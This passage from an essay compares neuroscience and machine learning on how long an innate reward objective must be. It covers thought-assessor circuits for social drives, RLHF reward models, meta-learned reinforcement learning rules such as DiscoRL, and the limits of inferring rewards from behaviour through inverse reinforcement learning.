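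*The heritability of human values* criticises shard theory using behaviour genetics, which studies how far genes explain differences between people. But if genes affect how much people value status, for example, that doesn't show that they act directly on the concept of status. They could instead make a simple reward stronger or make someone more easily excited.

Part of the dispute is about what counts as access to a learned concept. A thought assessor doesn't meet Turner's standard for access, since it has to learn which neurons to use and sometimes gets them wrong. Pope agrees that genes can influence learned concepts through the senses. Turner and Pope still disagree with Byrnes about whether learned concepts affect the reward itself. In Turner and Pope's account, crude cues produce rewards, and people come to value whatever led to those rewards. In Byrnes's account, predictions based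 on learned concepts go back into the innate circuits, which can then reward or punish a thought. The innate program needs crude detectors either way, but Byrnes's version would be longer because it also has to specify what the circuits do with each prediction.

### Shame before someone who is absent

In his interview with Patel, Marblestone imagined the AI researcher Yann LeCun hearing him describe LeCun's theory badly. The thought might make Marblestone ashamed and want to hide, even though LeCun isn't in the room. No innate detector could respond to an absent person, and podcasts are too recent for humans to have evolved a specific response to them.

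Thought assessors could explain this. When he was a child, an angry face or a raised voice would have set off an innate reaction. A thought assessor learned to predict that reaction, and the cortex's concept of an important person's disapproval turned out to be a good predictor. Imagining LeCun's disapproval activates the same concept, so he feels ashamed.

Turner and Pope could reply that disapproval in childhood often led to punishment or a loss of affection, so the thought of it became unpleasant. This account wouldn't require a thought assessor for shame, but it does less to explain why the feeling is so specific. Losing money is also unpleasant, but it doesn't usually make people blush. Still, ordinary conditioning can attach a particular bodily reaction to a new cue, as when Pavlov's dogs learned to salivate at a signal for food. A thought assessor is arguably an elaborate form of conditioning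 in which the cue can be any thought.

The example therefore doesn't settle the dispute. A better test would be whether children come to feel shame at disapproval that has never led to anything bad for them, but such children would be hard to find. Both accounts also need cues other than frowns, such as tone of voice, because people born blind feel shame too. Each cue might need its own detector.

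### A possible circuit for social instincts

Byrnes has proposed a more detailed circuit for compassion, spite and the wish for approval. A simplified version might look like this:

```
person = face or voice or touch or predicted_person
if person:
    their_pleasure = predict_pleasure(feelings_in_cortex)
    reward += arousal * friend * their_pleasure
```

The first line combines crude detectors for other people with a thought assessor, so it also works when we only think of someone. The value of `friend` is positive for friends and negative for enemies, and `arousal` is higher when more seems to be at stake.

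The difficult part is `their_pleasure`, because nobody can sense another person's feelings directly. Byrnes proposes reusing a thought assessor that has learned to predict our own pleasure or displeasure from the cortex's representation of how we feel. When `person` becomes true, the brainstem briefly draws attention away from the body, and the representation of feelings settles into whatever fits the rest of the current thought. If that thought is about a woman called Zoe who looks upset, the thought assessor signals displeasure, and the innate circuits can treat the displeasure as Zoe's. The thought assessor must not update at such moments, or it would learn that Zoe's distress doesn't predict our own.

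Suppose `their_pleasure` is −1 for someone who is upset. If the person is our boss, with `friend` at 0.5 and `arousal` at 0.9, the reward is −0.45. For a neighbour we like just as much but find less important, with `arousal` at 0.2, it is −0.1. If `friend` is −0.5, as it might be for a rival, the reward becomes positive and we enjoy their misfortune.

Byrnes realised that the same lines could also produce a desire for approval. The circuit responds most strongly when someone makes eye contact or speaks to us. At those moments they are usually thinking about us, so we learn to want people to be pleased with us in particular. In *Social drives 2*, he adds that just imagining someone's approval gives a faint version of the same reward. He guesses that some people may think about how they look to others 10,000 times a day. Imagined disapproval would work the same way, so a person could feel bad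 at the thought of LeCun listening and disapproving.

The code leaves a lot out, including why shame makes people blush or hide, and it relies on other instincts to calculate `friend`. One of Byrnes's suggestions is that people become friends in this sense if good things happen when they're around, such as getting a meal when we're hungry. Other social drives could reuse the same parts. For example, replacing `predict_pleasure` with a predictor of fear would produce a drive to make others afraid of us. But Byrnes noticed that such a circuit might also reward us for seeing a bully frighten our friend while also threatening us. He would prevent this by switching the circuit off whenever we're afraid, which adds another condition to the program.

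The direct evidence for the circuit is weak. Byrnes cites experiments in which rats freed other rats from restraints, but only those they were friendly towards. This is what we would expect if the circuit existed, but he acknowledges that the rats might find another rat's happy squeaks rewarding. He also expects, but hasn't checked, that people with low arousal, such as thrill-seekers, care more about status relative to compassion, because only strong signals like eye contact would activate their circuit.

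Nobody has found the circuit. Byrnes is confident about the innate detectors and thought assessors, but calls the specific social circuits he proposes speculative and "oversimplified at best". He says the neurons for `friend` are unknown, and he guesses that those for `person` are somewhere in the hypothalamus. He suggests looking for them by starting with an innate face detector, tracing which neurons it connects to, and studying each group in turn. A group that responded to voices and touch as well as faces would be a good candidate.

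## What hand-designed and learned objectives show about length

Until someone traces such circuits, we can read learning objectives in full only in machines. Engineers wrote most of these objectives, and automated searches found others. We can use them to see how much a short objective achieves, and whether good objectives are short even when nobody requires them to be.

### The length of a language model's objective

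Language models are first trained with a one-line loss for next-word prediction. A model with only this training continues whatever text it gets. If the text is a question, the model may answer it or add more questions, because lists of questions are common on the internet. Developers therefore train the model further with other objectives.

In 2022, Long Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI described how they did this for InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. People ranked different answers to the same request. A second network, the *reward model*, then learned to give each answer a score s, using this loss for every pair of answers:

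L = −log σ(s_better − s_worse)

The function σ turns the difference in scores into a probability. If the better answer scores 2 and the worse one 0.5, the probability is 0.82 and the loss is 0.20. Finally, the language model learned to write answers that the reward model scored highly, with a penalty for moving too far from its earlier behaviour.

The formula is short, but it is only used to train the reward model. The language model was then trained to get high scores from that reward model, which had six billion parameters. At two bytes each, the parameters take up 12 gigabytes, about 15 times as much as the human genome can hold.

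Most of that has little to do with what people prefer. The reward model started as a pre-trained language model, so its parameters already contained a great deal about language and the world. If we take the pre-trained model, the requests and the answers as given, only the rankings are new. There were about 33,000 requests with at most nine answers each, and a ranking of nine answers takes log₂(9!), or about 18.5 bits. The rankings therefore total at most about 76 kilobytes, which is less than the 120 kilobytes of a 3,000-line program.

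So the same objective could be one line, 76 kilobytes or 12 gigabytes long. A newborn brain couldn't use the 76-kilobyte version, because an innate objective can't assume concepts that have to be learned. Still, the reward model resembles one of Byrnes's thought assessors, which also learns to judge complicated situations from simple labels. In both cases, the labels need little information and most of the knowledge comes from elsewhere. But the people who labelled answers for InstructGPT used everything they knew about good answers, whereas a baby's innate circuits would have to produce labels from crude cues.

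By 2026, developers were training language models on a mixture of rewards. In mathematics and programming, the reward can be a simple check, such as 1 if the code passes its tests and 0 if it doesn't. Two formulas that turn such rewards into learning, as Luo (2026) notes in *Self-discovering RL in the Era of Experience*, are PPO and GRPO. GRPO compares several answers to the same question:

advantage = (reward − average reward) / standard deviation of the rewards

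If two of eight answers are right, each right answer has an advantage of 1.73 and each wrong one has an advantage of −0.58, and the model becomes more likely to write answers like the right ones. This formula stays the same whatever the developers reward, so it is closer to a learning rule than to a goal. The goal is specified by the checks that decide which answers are right. "Reward code that passes its tests" is one line, but 10,000 programming problems with ten lines of tests each would add 100,000 lines.

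No program can check whether an answer is tactful, so developers also have language models grade answers by written instructions. Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models, which the company published in January 2026 and uses in training, has more than 20,000 words. At six characters per word, it is about as long as the 3,000-line program, but it is much less self-contained. Just as the genome depends on a cell to read it, the constitution depends on a grader that has already learned what words like "honest" mean.

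A language model can learn grammar and many facts from a one-line objective, but developers needed much more than one line to get the behaviour they wanted. This doesn't tell us how long the brain's objective is, because developers can add instructions in English whenever a model misbehaves, which evolution could not do.

### Searching over small programs

Engineers may write short objectives simply because people like tidy formulas. *Meta-learning* reduces the influence of this preference by using an outer search that tests many objectives or learning rules on inner learners and keeps the ones that work.

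*Evolving Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (Co-Reyes, Miao and colleagues, 2021) searched over loss functions. Each candidate was a small graph of operations, such as adding two numbers or taking the larger of them. The researchers trained agents with each candidate on simple tasks, then made random changes to the candidates that did well. Starting from scratch, the search rediscovered temporal-difference learning, the theory that fits many recordings from dopamine neurons.

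They also started a search from DQN, a method that DeepMind had used to learn Atari video games. DQN learns an estimate Q of the future reward from taking an action. Its target is

Y = reward now + γ × (highest Q among the next actions)

and its loss is (Q − Y)². One of the best rules from the search was

L = (Q − Y)² + 0.1Q

The extra term counteracts a known tendency for the target Y to be too high. Suppose two actions are really worth 0, but errors make each estimate either 1 or −1 with equal chance. The higher of the two estimates, which Y uses, is then 0.5 on average. Under the new loss, Q settles at Y − 0.05, which offsets some of this error. This rule and one other also worked well on Atari games, even though the added term is only a few characters long.

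However, the researchers limited the programs to 20 operations to keep the search manageable. They also supplied operations and inputs that made temporal-difference learning easy to write. The result shows that good short rules exist, but not whether longer ones are better, because the search considered only short rules.

In *Meta-learning curiosity algorithms* (2020), Ferran Alet and colleagues searched for programs that compute an extra reward for exploring. They compared the outer search to evolution and the inner learning to a single life. The survey *Evolutionary Reinforcement Learning* (2023) reports that the search found programs similar to novelty search, which favours behaviour unlike anything tried before, and that these programs worked in a much broader range of environments.

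These programs were short partly because their building blocks were large. A single block could be a neural network with its own gradient descent, or a memory of past situations. Evolution would have had to build the equivalent of each block in the brain, though a block the cortex already had for other purposes would add nothing to the length.

Chris Lu and colleagues took a different route in 2022. They let a small neural network learn part of PPO, then looked at what it had learned and wrote a formula that did roughly the same. PPO limits how far an agent changes its behaviour in one step by subtracting a penalty. Let ρ be the new probability of an action divided by the old one, and A be how much better than expected the action turned out. When A is positive, their penalty is

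(ρ − 1)A − 2 tanh((ρ − 1)A/2), or zero if that is negative

A second line of similar length covers actions that turned out worse than expected. If A is 1, the penalty for making an action 1.5 times as likely is only 0.01, but the penalty for making it three times as likely is 0.48. According to Goldie, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *How Should We Meta-Learn Reinforcement Learning Algorithms?*, such a network needs only seven inputs and one layer of 128 units, or about a thousand weights. A person recognised the pattern in those learned weights and reduced it to two lines.

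### DiscoRL

The most successful search so far, by Oh, Kemaev and colleagues (2025) at Google DeepMind, used a neural network, the *meta-network*, as the learning rule instead of producing a formula. They called the resulting rules DiscoRL.

In the inner loop, many agents play different games. Each agent outputs probabilities for its next actions, along with some predictions that have no assigned meaning. The meta-network takes in the agent's rewards and outputs over a stretch of play, and produces targets for them. The agent then changes its weights to reduce

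L = D(target actions ‖ its actions) + D(target predictions ‖ its predictions)

where D measures the distance between two sets of probabilities, as in the free energy formula. (The full loss has a further term of this kind and a standard one.) If an agent chooses left and right equally often and the meta-network's target is 70% left, the first term is 0.08, and the agent will go left more often.

In the outer loop, the researchers measure how much reward the agents earn after learning this way. They calculate how a small change to each of the meta-network's weights would have affected that reward, then adjust the weights to increase it. At first, the meta-network's targets are random and the agents learn nothing useful. After many rounds, the meta-network becomes a good learning rule. The researchers then freeze it and use it to train new agents from scratch.

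The search found the first rule, Disco57, using 57 Atari games. Researchers usually score these games so that 0 is random play and 1 is human performance. Agents trained with Disco57 averaged 13.86 over the middle half of their results, higher than with any earlier learning rule. The rule also worked in games not used in the search. It did better than all published methods on ProcGen, a set of games with randomly generated levels, and its score in the dungeon game NetHack would have placed third in a 2021 competition.

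It carried over so well partly because the meta-network's inputs are rewards, probabilities and predictions, which are available in any game, rather than images of the screen. Some of the meaningless predictions also became useful signals that a large reward was coming, or that the agent's choices were about to become more or less random.

More varied games produced a better rule. Oh and colleagues made a second rule, Disco103, by adding ProcGen games and the three-dimensional tasks of DMLab-30 to the search. It was about as good as Disco57 on Atari and better on the other tests, reaching human level in Crafter, a survival game that neither search had used. In the earlier *Discovering Reinforcement Learning Algorithms*, Oh, Hessel and colleagues (2020) had trained a rule only on toy environments. Agents using that rule could also learn Atari games, but not nearly so well.

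Disco103 has 754,778 parameters, according to *disco-103*, Asystemoffields's description of a converted copy of the network. At four bytes each, the parameters take up 3 megabytes, about 25 times as much as the 3,000-line program. They would still fit easily into the 83 megabytes of human DNA that selection seems to constrain.

The shortest program for the rule could be much smaller than its list of weights. Oh and colleagues made every part of the search deterministic, so running it again would produce the same weights. For Disco57, the program could therefore consist of the search code, an Atari emulator and the games. Most Atari cartridges held 4 to 8 kilobytes, so the code for 57 games takes up around half a megabyte or less. The program would need thousands of processor cores and several days to produce the weights, but running time doesn't count towards description length. The program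 would be useless as an explanation, because nobody could work out from it how the rule learns.

Understanding the rule would be a more useful way to shorten it. Disco103 has a memory that carries over from one update to the next. Luo tested what the memory does in Catch, a small game in which the agent moves a paddle under a falling ball, by multiplying all the rewards by different amounts and comparing the normal rule with one whose memory was erased after every update. Disco103 learned well with its memory whether the rewards were a thousand times smaller or larger than normal, but failed to learn from the smaller rewards when the memory was erased. So the memory seems to help the rule adjust to small rewards.

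A person could perhaps write that adjustment in a few lines. An existing method, PopArt, rescales an agent's estimates to suit the size of its rewards. When Luo made the rewards a thousand times larger, PopArt raised a standard learning method's score from 0.002 to 0.996. But it didn't help with very small rewards, so it doesn't replace Disco103's memory. Nobody has written a short formula for the whole rule.

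### Whether shorter rules work better on new tasks

A short rule might transfer better because it has less room for details of the tasks that produced it. Goldie and colleagues tested this by comparing several ways to represent a learned rule. They trained neural networks, trained new networks to imitate them, searched for formulas that imitated the original networks, and asked a language model to propose rules as code.

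When the rule was PPO's penalty, the language model's programs did worst on the training tasks but best on new ones. Most of the programs in the comparison had between 4 and 16 statements, but the success of the language model's programs on new tasks may have had little to do with their length. The language model started from PPO and stayed close to it, and PPO already works on a wide range of tasks because people have tested it on so many.

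The short programs failed when the rule had more inputs. OPEN is a learned rule for changing an agent's weights, and its inputs include how far training has progressed and how many of the agent's units have stopped responding. Goldie and colleagues found that a network could use all these inputs, but the formulas and the language model's programs both did very badly. The formulas ended up almost constant, and the language model couldn't use the extra inputs well even when told what they meant. They concluded that turning a network into a formula is unlikely to improve performance, although others had suggested it would help with new tasks.

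The researchers had more success making the networks smaller. One learned rule had about 200,000 parameters. Halving the width of every layer removes roughly three quarters of them, yet the smaller network did slightly better on new tasks. This suggests much of the original size was unnecessary. For other rules, the smaller networks sometimes did worse. They ran each search only once because of the cost, so another run could have turned out differently.

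Language models have since taken on larger parts of the search. In *RLDiscover*, Li, Ge and colleagues (2026) started from three standard learning methods and had a language model rewrite up to five parts of each, including the loss functions and the rules for exploring. The rewritten methods did better on all 26 combinations of method and task. For SAC, one of the three, the median gain was 39.8%, but only 2.6% when the search began from stronger versions that other programmers had written.

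In 16 of the 17 best SAC programs, the search replaced the squared error with a loss that grows more slowly for large errors. The Huber loss, for example, is ½e² for errors up to 1 and |e| − ½ beyond that, so an error of 10 gives a loss of 9.5 instead of the 50 that ½e² would give. This prevents a few wild estimates from dominating the learning. The change takes one line of code, and statisticians have used the Huber loss since the 1960s.

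Li and colleagues also tried four of the programs on walking and running tasks that the search for them had not used. Three did better than the standard method on six or seven of eight such tasks. The fourth did better on only two, apparently because it contained fixed step counts that suited its original task. A program that used "halfway through training" transferred better than one that used a number of steps. Both kinds of instruction are equally short, so the difference here came from the choice of quantities.

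Sygkounas, Loutfi and Persson (2026), in *Evolutionary Discovery of Reinforcement Learning Algorithms via Large Language Models*, prohibited the usual methods, including temporal-difference learning. Their two best rules were far more complicated. One learns a model of the world, simulates many sequences of actions, scores them, improves the best ones over several rounds, and trains the agent to copy their first actions. It also uses extra losses to keep learning stable. The other rule rewards actions that strongly affect how good the predicted outcome is. This is a little like empowerment, except that it needs an existing reward to define what is good.

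These rules were competitive on some tasks outside the search and worse on others. The first scored 248 in a swimming task, where PPO scored 95, but 1,604 in a walking task, where PPO scored 3,163. Sygkounas and colleagues tuned the rules' settings for each task before testing them, so the scores aren't a pure test of transfer. They describe the rules as new combinations of known methods. Temporal-difference learning does a lot in one line, and the search needed many more parts to do the same job without it.

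### Searching for rewards

None of these rules contains a goal. Disco103 uses the score from whichever game the agent is playing, and would train an agent to lose if losing earned points. We can therefore infer little from the length of a learning rule about how many drives the brain needs. Curiosity programs come closer to containing a goal because they produce their own reward, but they don't encode whether food is good.

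Singh, Lewis and Barto asked the corresponding question about rewards in 2009, when they created the hungry and thirsty animals described earlier. If F is fitness and h is the whole history of a life, the *optimal reward problem* is to find

r* = the reward r for which the average of F(h) is highest

where the average is over the environments an animal might be born into. The learner is fixed, and r changes only what it learns towards.

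If a learner knew exactly how its world worked and could plan to the end of its life, no reward could be better than fitness, because the learner would already be choosing whatever led to the most fitness. Real learners have limits, and a different reward can make up for some of them. A reward that copied fitness gave the simulated animals nothing for drinking, so they had to discover that they couldn't eat while thirsty. Under the best reward, drinking immediately raised a hungry animal's reward from −0.05 to −0.01 per step, so the animal still had to find water but didn't have to work out that drinking was good.

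In another of their simulations, food appeared in closed boxes, but only during the second half of an animal's life. The best rewards encouraged opening boxes from the beginning. Young animals therefore opened empty boxes, which someone who saw only the young animals might have called play. This did nothing for their fitness at the time, but they were skilled at opening boxes when the food arrived.

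Jonathan Sorg, Singh and Lewis extended the idea in 2010 to other limits, such as planning only a few steps ahead. The same year, Scott Niekum, Barto and Lee Spector searched for rewards written as small programs. They suggested that such a search is most useful when environments vary, when they change within a lifetime, or when lifetimes are short. All three conditions apply to animals.

This is a reason to expect the innate objective to be longer than evolution's criterion, because a learner with limited time needs separate rewards for things that lead to descendants. The better it can work out for itself what leads to descendants, the fewer of these rewards it needs. A human may therefore need fewer than a mouse in some areas, although human childhood also gives evolution more opportunity to add rewards for practice.

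Later researchers let neural networks learn the reward. In *What Can Learned Intrinsic Rewards Capture?* (2020), Zeyu Zheng and colleagues simulated agents that spent their lives collecting three kinds of object. The value of each kind differed from one life to the next:

| Object | Possible value |
|---|---|
| A | −1 to 1 |
| B | −0.5 to 0 |
| C | 0 to 0.5 |

The learned reward encouraged agents to try A early in life, to keep collecting it if it was valuable, and otherwise to collect C. It discouraged them from collecting B, which was never worth having. The reward came from a network with a memory of the agent's whole life, but a person could write the strategy in about three lines.

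The researchers then gave the agents different controls, for example by swapping the effects of their actions. The learned reward still worked, because it concerned which objects to collect, not how to move. Agents that had learned a way of behaving instead of a reward did much worse. Evolution could benefit in the same way. If a species' legs got longer over many generations, its liking for fruit would still be useful, but an innate program for exactly how to climb would have to change.

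Language models can also write rewards. In *Eureka* (2024), Yecheng Jason Ma and colleagues had GPT-4 write reward functions for simulated robots, test them, and improve them using the results. On 83% of 29 tasks, GPT-4's rewards worked better than ones written by experts. The programs were typically a few dozen lines long, but the simulator supplied inputs such as the position of a hand or the speed of a spinning pen. Like hunger and thirst in the simulated animals, these inputs were already available, so the reward programs didn't need code to compute them.

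### How far the comparison with evolution goes

Evolution, like the searches that produce learned objectives, shapes how individual learners learn. But these searches differ from evolution in how much computation they use, how long they allow an objective to be, and which environments the learners are in.

*GREMLIN* (Gaspard, 2026) reports that Disco57 reached its best form after about 34 billion steps of play. That is 18 or 72 years of continuous play, depending on whether a step is one frame of the game or four. Evolution had far more experience to draw on, since a single generation of 10,000 people who each live 30 years accumulates 300,000 years of it.

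Evolution made much poorer use of it, however. DiscoRL's outer loop calculates how to improve each of 754,778 weights. Natural selection acts only on how many offspring an animal leaves, which depends on luck as well as on how the animal learned. Luck affects computer searches too. Li and colleagues trained agents three times with the same program and got scores of 2.9, 2,887.3 and 3.9. A slightly better reward function might therefore need many generations to spread. This would favour changes that help on their own, such as one more drive, over a compact equation that is useless until every part is in place. But the rediscovery of temporal-difference learning shows that a search by small random changes can also find a compact formula.

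We can't read the brain's length off the lengths of the rules that these searches found, because researchers mostly chose those lengths beforehand:

| Learned rule | Size |
|---|---|
| Co-Reyes and colleagues' loss functions | at most 20 operations |
| OPEN | about 1,000 parameters |
| The rule that Goldie and colleagues shrank | about 200,000 parameters |
| Disco103 | 754,778 parameters |

Short programs also have an advantage because there are fewer of them. With 20 kinds of operation, there are 3.2 million sequences of five operations but about 10²⁶ sequences of 20, even if we ignore the different ways to connect them. Co-Reyes and colleagues tested roughly 20,000 programs, so a good rule with five operations was far easier to find than one that needed 20.

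Evolution has no fixed limit of this kind. Genes can be duplicated and the copies can gain new functions, and genomes often keep DNA that does nothing. Evolution's bias towards short programs is probably weaker and comes from mutation, because longer instructions have more places where a random change can do damage. So the brain's objective could well be longer than anything these searches have allowed.

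Researchers could find out what length a task needs by repeating a search with different size limits and seeing where performance stops improving. Shuvaev and colleagues did something similar when they compressed innate skills, and Goldie and colleagues' half-width networks are a first step for learning rules. Nobody has done this for innate rewards in a world as complicated as an animal's.

The worlds in these searches are much narrower than that. Gaspard followed DiscoRL's procedure but replaced its games with 16 random ones, in which neural networks with random weights determined what happened and what earned a reward. The resulting rule was better than an untrained one on all 26 test games, including six that people had designed, but worse than DQN on most of them. Every random game lasted exactly 128 steps and gave a reward at each step, so the search did little to favor rules that work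 when success takes a long time. The search also used far less computing than DiscoRL, which may explain part of the gap.

Disco103 has limits outside its usual conditions. Gaspard used it to train small networks that received lists of numbers instead of pictures, and it did better than DQN on only two of six games. The numbers were the contents of the game's memory for the four Atari games and the state of the simulation for the other two. Luo found that Disco103 appeared to recover faster than DQN when the controls in Catch were reversed, but this advantage disappeared when both methods kept the same amount of past experience to learn from. Goldie, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Procedural Generation of Algorithm Discovery Tasks in Machine Learning*, report more generally that algorithms from automated searches often do worse on new tasks than on those used to develop them.

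DiscoRL's games also lacked other learners. Luo and Li (2026), in *From Single-Agent Self-Discovery to Multi-Agent Adaptation*, used Disco103 to train an agent to navigate alongside a partner that was also learning. The team's score rose by 1.07 in short training runs. But when they paired the trained agent with the partner as it had been at the start, the score was 0.12 lower than before training. The partner had apparently learned to make up for the agent's weaknesses. Humans evolved among other people who were learning, so natural selection could have favored an objective that handles this, whereas DiscoRL's search could not.

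The length of the best reward may depend even more on the world than on the learner. Singh, Lewis and Barto's animals needed a reward of only four numbers because their world contained nothing but food, water and walls. Adding a predator or a poisonous plant would probably make another reward useful if the danger stayed the same across generations and was too deadly to learn about by experience. Dangers that varied between lives would instead favour curiosity or some other general drive. A search that added such features one at a time could show whether the best reward needs another term for each feature or whether a few general terms begin to cover them.

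## Recovering an objective from behaviour and brain recordings

Researchers can't rerun evolution to see which rewards it produces, so if people and animals have an innate objective, researchers must infer it from behaviour, neural responses and the connections between neurons. Even a reward function only a few lines long could be hard to find this way, because different objectives can fit the same data. An objective is *identifiable* from a given kind of data if those data could, in principle, distinguish it from the alternatives.

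### Inferring a reward from behaviour

*Inverse reinforcement learning* infers a reward function from behaviour, whereas reinforcement learning finds behaviour that earns as much reward as possible under a given reward function. In *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000), Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell suggested that inverse reinforcement learning could reveal what a natural system is optimising. They described the set of all reward functions under which a given behaviour is the best possible. This set always includes a reward of zero for everything, because that makes all behaviours equally good.

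Ruling out the zero reward still leaves many possibilities. Suppose a mouse is in a corridor with a far end, a middle and a burrow. It moves one place at each time step, and the trial ends when it reaches the burrow. If γ is 0.9, these two reward functions lead to the same behaviour:

| | Reward for reaching the burrow | Reward for getting closer |
|---|---|---|
| Far end to middle | 0 | 4.5 |
| Middle back to far end | 0 | −5 |
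| Middle to burrow | 10 | 5 |
| Total for going straight from the far end to the burrow | 9 | 9 |
| Total if the mouse turns back once | 7.29 | 7.29 |

The second function comes from the first by the formula

new reward = old reward + γφ(next place) − φ(present place)

where φ can be any set of numbers, one for each place. Here it is 5 in the middle and 0 elsewhere. Over a whole route to the burrow, the φ terms cancel except for the one at the starting point, which the mouse can't change. The first function needs one rule and the second needs three, so we can't even infer the length of the reward function from the mouse's behaviour.

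Watching an agent in several environments can help recover its objective. Kareem Amin and Satinder Singh, in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016), simulated an agent in a grid of 100 squares. One square was worth 10, five were worth 1, and the rest nothing. The experimenter could build walls and had to infer the value of every square. With only one maze, even the lowest error was more than 5. Choosing a series of informative mazes gave a much lower error.

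Walls help because they can force the agent to choose between a small reward nearby and a large one far away. With γ at 0.9, an agent should walk up to 21 extra steps for a square worth ten times as much. The experimenter can measure the ratio of the two rewards by finding the distance at which the agent switches from one to the other.

This method assumes that reward depends only on where the agent is. In the corridor, the rewards depend on steps between places, and no arrangement of walls would distinguish the two functions. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, showed that if an agent chooses somewhat randomly and its reward depends on both place and action, observers can recover that reward, up to a constant, from its behaviour in sufficiently different environments or under two different values of γ. Experimenters would find the second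 hard to arrange with a mouse, because they can't easily change how much it values future rewards, whereas they can rebuild a maze.

### Why a preference for simplicity isn't enough

These methods assume that the agent chooses well, or at least that its mistakes are random. But people also make systematic mistakes, which an observer could confuse with unusual goals. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) argue in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* that preferring the simplest explanation of the behaviour doesn't solve this problem.

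They divide a person into a reward function R and a *planner* p, which turns the reward into behaviour and includes all the person's biases. If π is the behaviour, then π = p(R). They also assume that the observer already knows what the person would do in every possible situation, so further observation can't help. Suppose the person often eats cake. All of these pairs fit perfectly:

| Reward | Planner |
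|---|---|
| Enjoys cake, wants to be healthy, and so on | Pursues these goals with ordinary human lapses |
| Zero for everything | Does what the person does, whatever the reward |
| 1 for doing what the person does, otherwise 0 | Takes the action with the highest immediate reward |
| −1 for doing what the person does, otherwise 0 | Takes the action with the lowest immediate reward |
| The exact opposite of the first row | Pursues the opposite of its reward, with the same lapses |

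The middle three are absurd, but they are also short. Any pair that fits must determine π, because running the planner on the reward produces it. The shortest description of a pair therefore can't be much shorter than the shortest description of π. But we can build each of the three absurd pairs from π by adding a few symbols. In the notation of description length,

K(absurd pair) ≤ K(π) + c₁ ≤ K(any pair that fits) + c₁ + c₂

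where c₁ and c₂ are small constants in any ordinary programming language. So the absurd pairs are always among the shortest. The last pair in the table is only slightly longer than the first, because it just adds two minus signs.

Armstrong and Mindermann considered other ways to measure simplicity. Penalising slow programs doesn't help, because the planner that ignores its reward takes no longer to run than π. Requiring the planner and the reward to be equally complex would exclude the three absurd pairs, but not a mixture that uses one of them in some situations and another in the rest.

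The online post *Toy model of preference bias and extra information* gives an example in which someone hears a random number before naming a price for chocolate. If the number affects the price, the effect could be a bias or an odd but genuine preference. Choosing among six such explanations takes log₂(6), or about 2.6 bits. Letting the person choose the number wouldn't settle the question, because a model of a perfectly rational person with strange tastes could fit whatever they did. Behaviour therefore can't supply the missing information, even though there may be very little of it.

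### What this implies for an innate objective

Armstrong and Mindermann proved that the absurd pairs are short, but they only conjecture that the sensible pair is longer. One reason is that human biases are very detailed. For example, an irrelevant number seems to affect what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine, and a sensible pair would have to capture this. Another is that people disagree about what is rational, so any pair contains information about whoever chose it. They also point out that nobody has found a simple method for separating goals from biases, despite a very long search.

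These reasons don't show that the sensible pair is longer than the shortest description of the behaviour. The laws of physics and the universe's starting conditions might be the shortest way to describe a record of events, even though they also imply what would have happened under other conditions, which the record doesn't. Likewise, if a brain has a compact objective and learning rule, the shortest program that reproduces a person's behaviour might work by running that objective and learning rule. The absurd pairs would then have to include that program too, making them slightly longer.

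But a difference of a few symbols is too small to rely on, since a different programming language could reverse it. Even if researchers found the shortest program, it would have no label showing which part, if any, was the reward.

The pair with two minus signs is less of a problem here. Maximising R and minimising −R describe the same brain, just as an engineer can write the same objective as a reward or a loss. The sign matters for working out whether someone likes cake, but it doesn't affect the length of the program.

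Researchers usually deal with the ambiguity by making assumptions about the planner. A common one is that people choose better options more often, according to

P(action) = e^(βQ(action)) / (sum of the same expression over all the actions)

where Q is how good an action is and β sets how reliably the person chooses well. If a mouse chooses sugar water over plain water 88% of the time, the difference in Q is about 2/β. However, this assumption treats mistakes as random. If someone loses at chess every week, the model may conclude that they enjoy losing.

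Looking inside the agent can provide some of the missing information. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine Alice playing poker with Bob. Her cards are very strong, but he has been playing confidently, as though his were even stronger. She stays in the hand, which could be because she wants his money and is relying on her cards, or because she wants to please him by letting him win and is relying on his confidence. Her choice is the same in both cases, but her algorithm uses different information.

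This only helps if we know what the variables in her algorithm stand for. Byrnes asked Armstrong whether a perfect model of the brain would help, and guessed that it wouldn't without a further function that turns the model into beliefs, preferences and biases.

Innate circuits should be easier to label than acquired preferences, because their inputs often come from nerves or hormones that researchers already understand. A neuron that responds to leptin and makes a mouse eat probably has something to do with hunger, however rational or irrational the mouse is. *NeuroAI for AI Safety* (2024), a review of how neuroscience could make AI safer, recommends tracing the connections into the brain's dopamine areas. Researchers have begun to trace different components of reward in fruit flies and circuits for social needs in mice. A wiring diagram alone wouldn't show how the signals combine, so researchers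 would also need to activate or silence the cells.

### Rewards inferred from mice

Several research teams have tested inverse reinforcement learning on mice in a dark labyrinth with 127 junctions and end points. Ten mice were short of water and ten were not, and all had seven hours to explore. One end point supplied water to a mouse at most once every 90 seconds. A single fixed reward for that place can't explain why a mouse would leave after drinking, so researchers let the reward switch between a few *intentions*.

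*Multi-intention Inverse Q-learning for Interpretable Behavior Representation* (2023) analysed about 200 paths through a labyrinth from each group of mice and found that a model with two intentions best balanced accuracy and simplicity. The thirsty mice first headed for the water, then gradually returned to the entrance. An intention to explore kept mice in the labyrinth.

A newer method, the *Probabilistic Recurrent Intention Switching Model* (2026), also learned how much of a mouse's recent history affects its intention. It predicted the thirsty mice's behaviour better than an earlier method, scoring −0.65 compared with −0.73, where 0 is perfect. If these scores are averages per move, the new model typically gave the mouse's actual move a probability of about 0.52, and the old one about 0.48.

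These results are sensible, but the recovered rewards are not innate drives. A reward map with one number for each place in the labyrinth would need 127 numbers per intention. It would also have to change if someone moved the water, even though the mouse's thirst would stay the same. Most of the map's information is about the labyrinth. The innate part could be as short as "reward water when thirsty", which the researchers already knew.

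Drives that researchers don't already know about are harder to find. In *Learning Reusable Behavioral Motifs for Continuous Animal Behavior Modeling* (2025), the reward is a weighted sum of features, with weights that can change over time. This keeps the calculation manageable, but the method can't find a drive that depends on something missing from the features. The researchers also recovered rewards only where the animal has a limited set of positions and actions, not for freely moving mice.

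*Distributional Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2025) inferred rewards from the behaviour of mice freely exploring an arena without food or water. The inferred reward had a correlation of about 0.3 with measured dopamine. That is encouraging for a method that used only behaviour, but it accounts for only about 9% of the variation. We also wouldn't expect a perfect match if dopamine signals prediction errors rather than reward.

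### Rewards inferred from neurons

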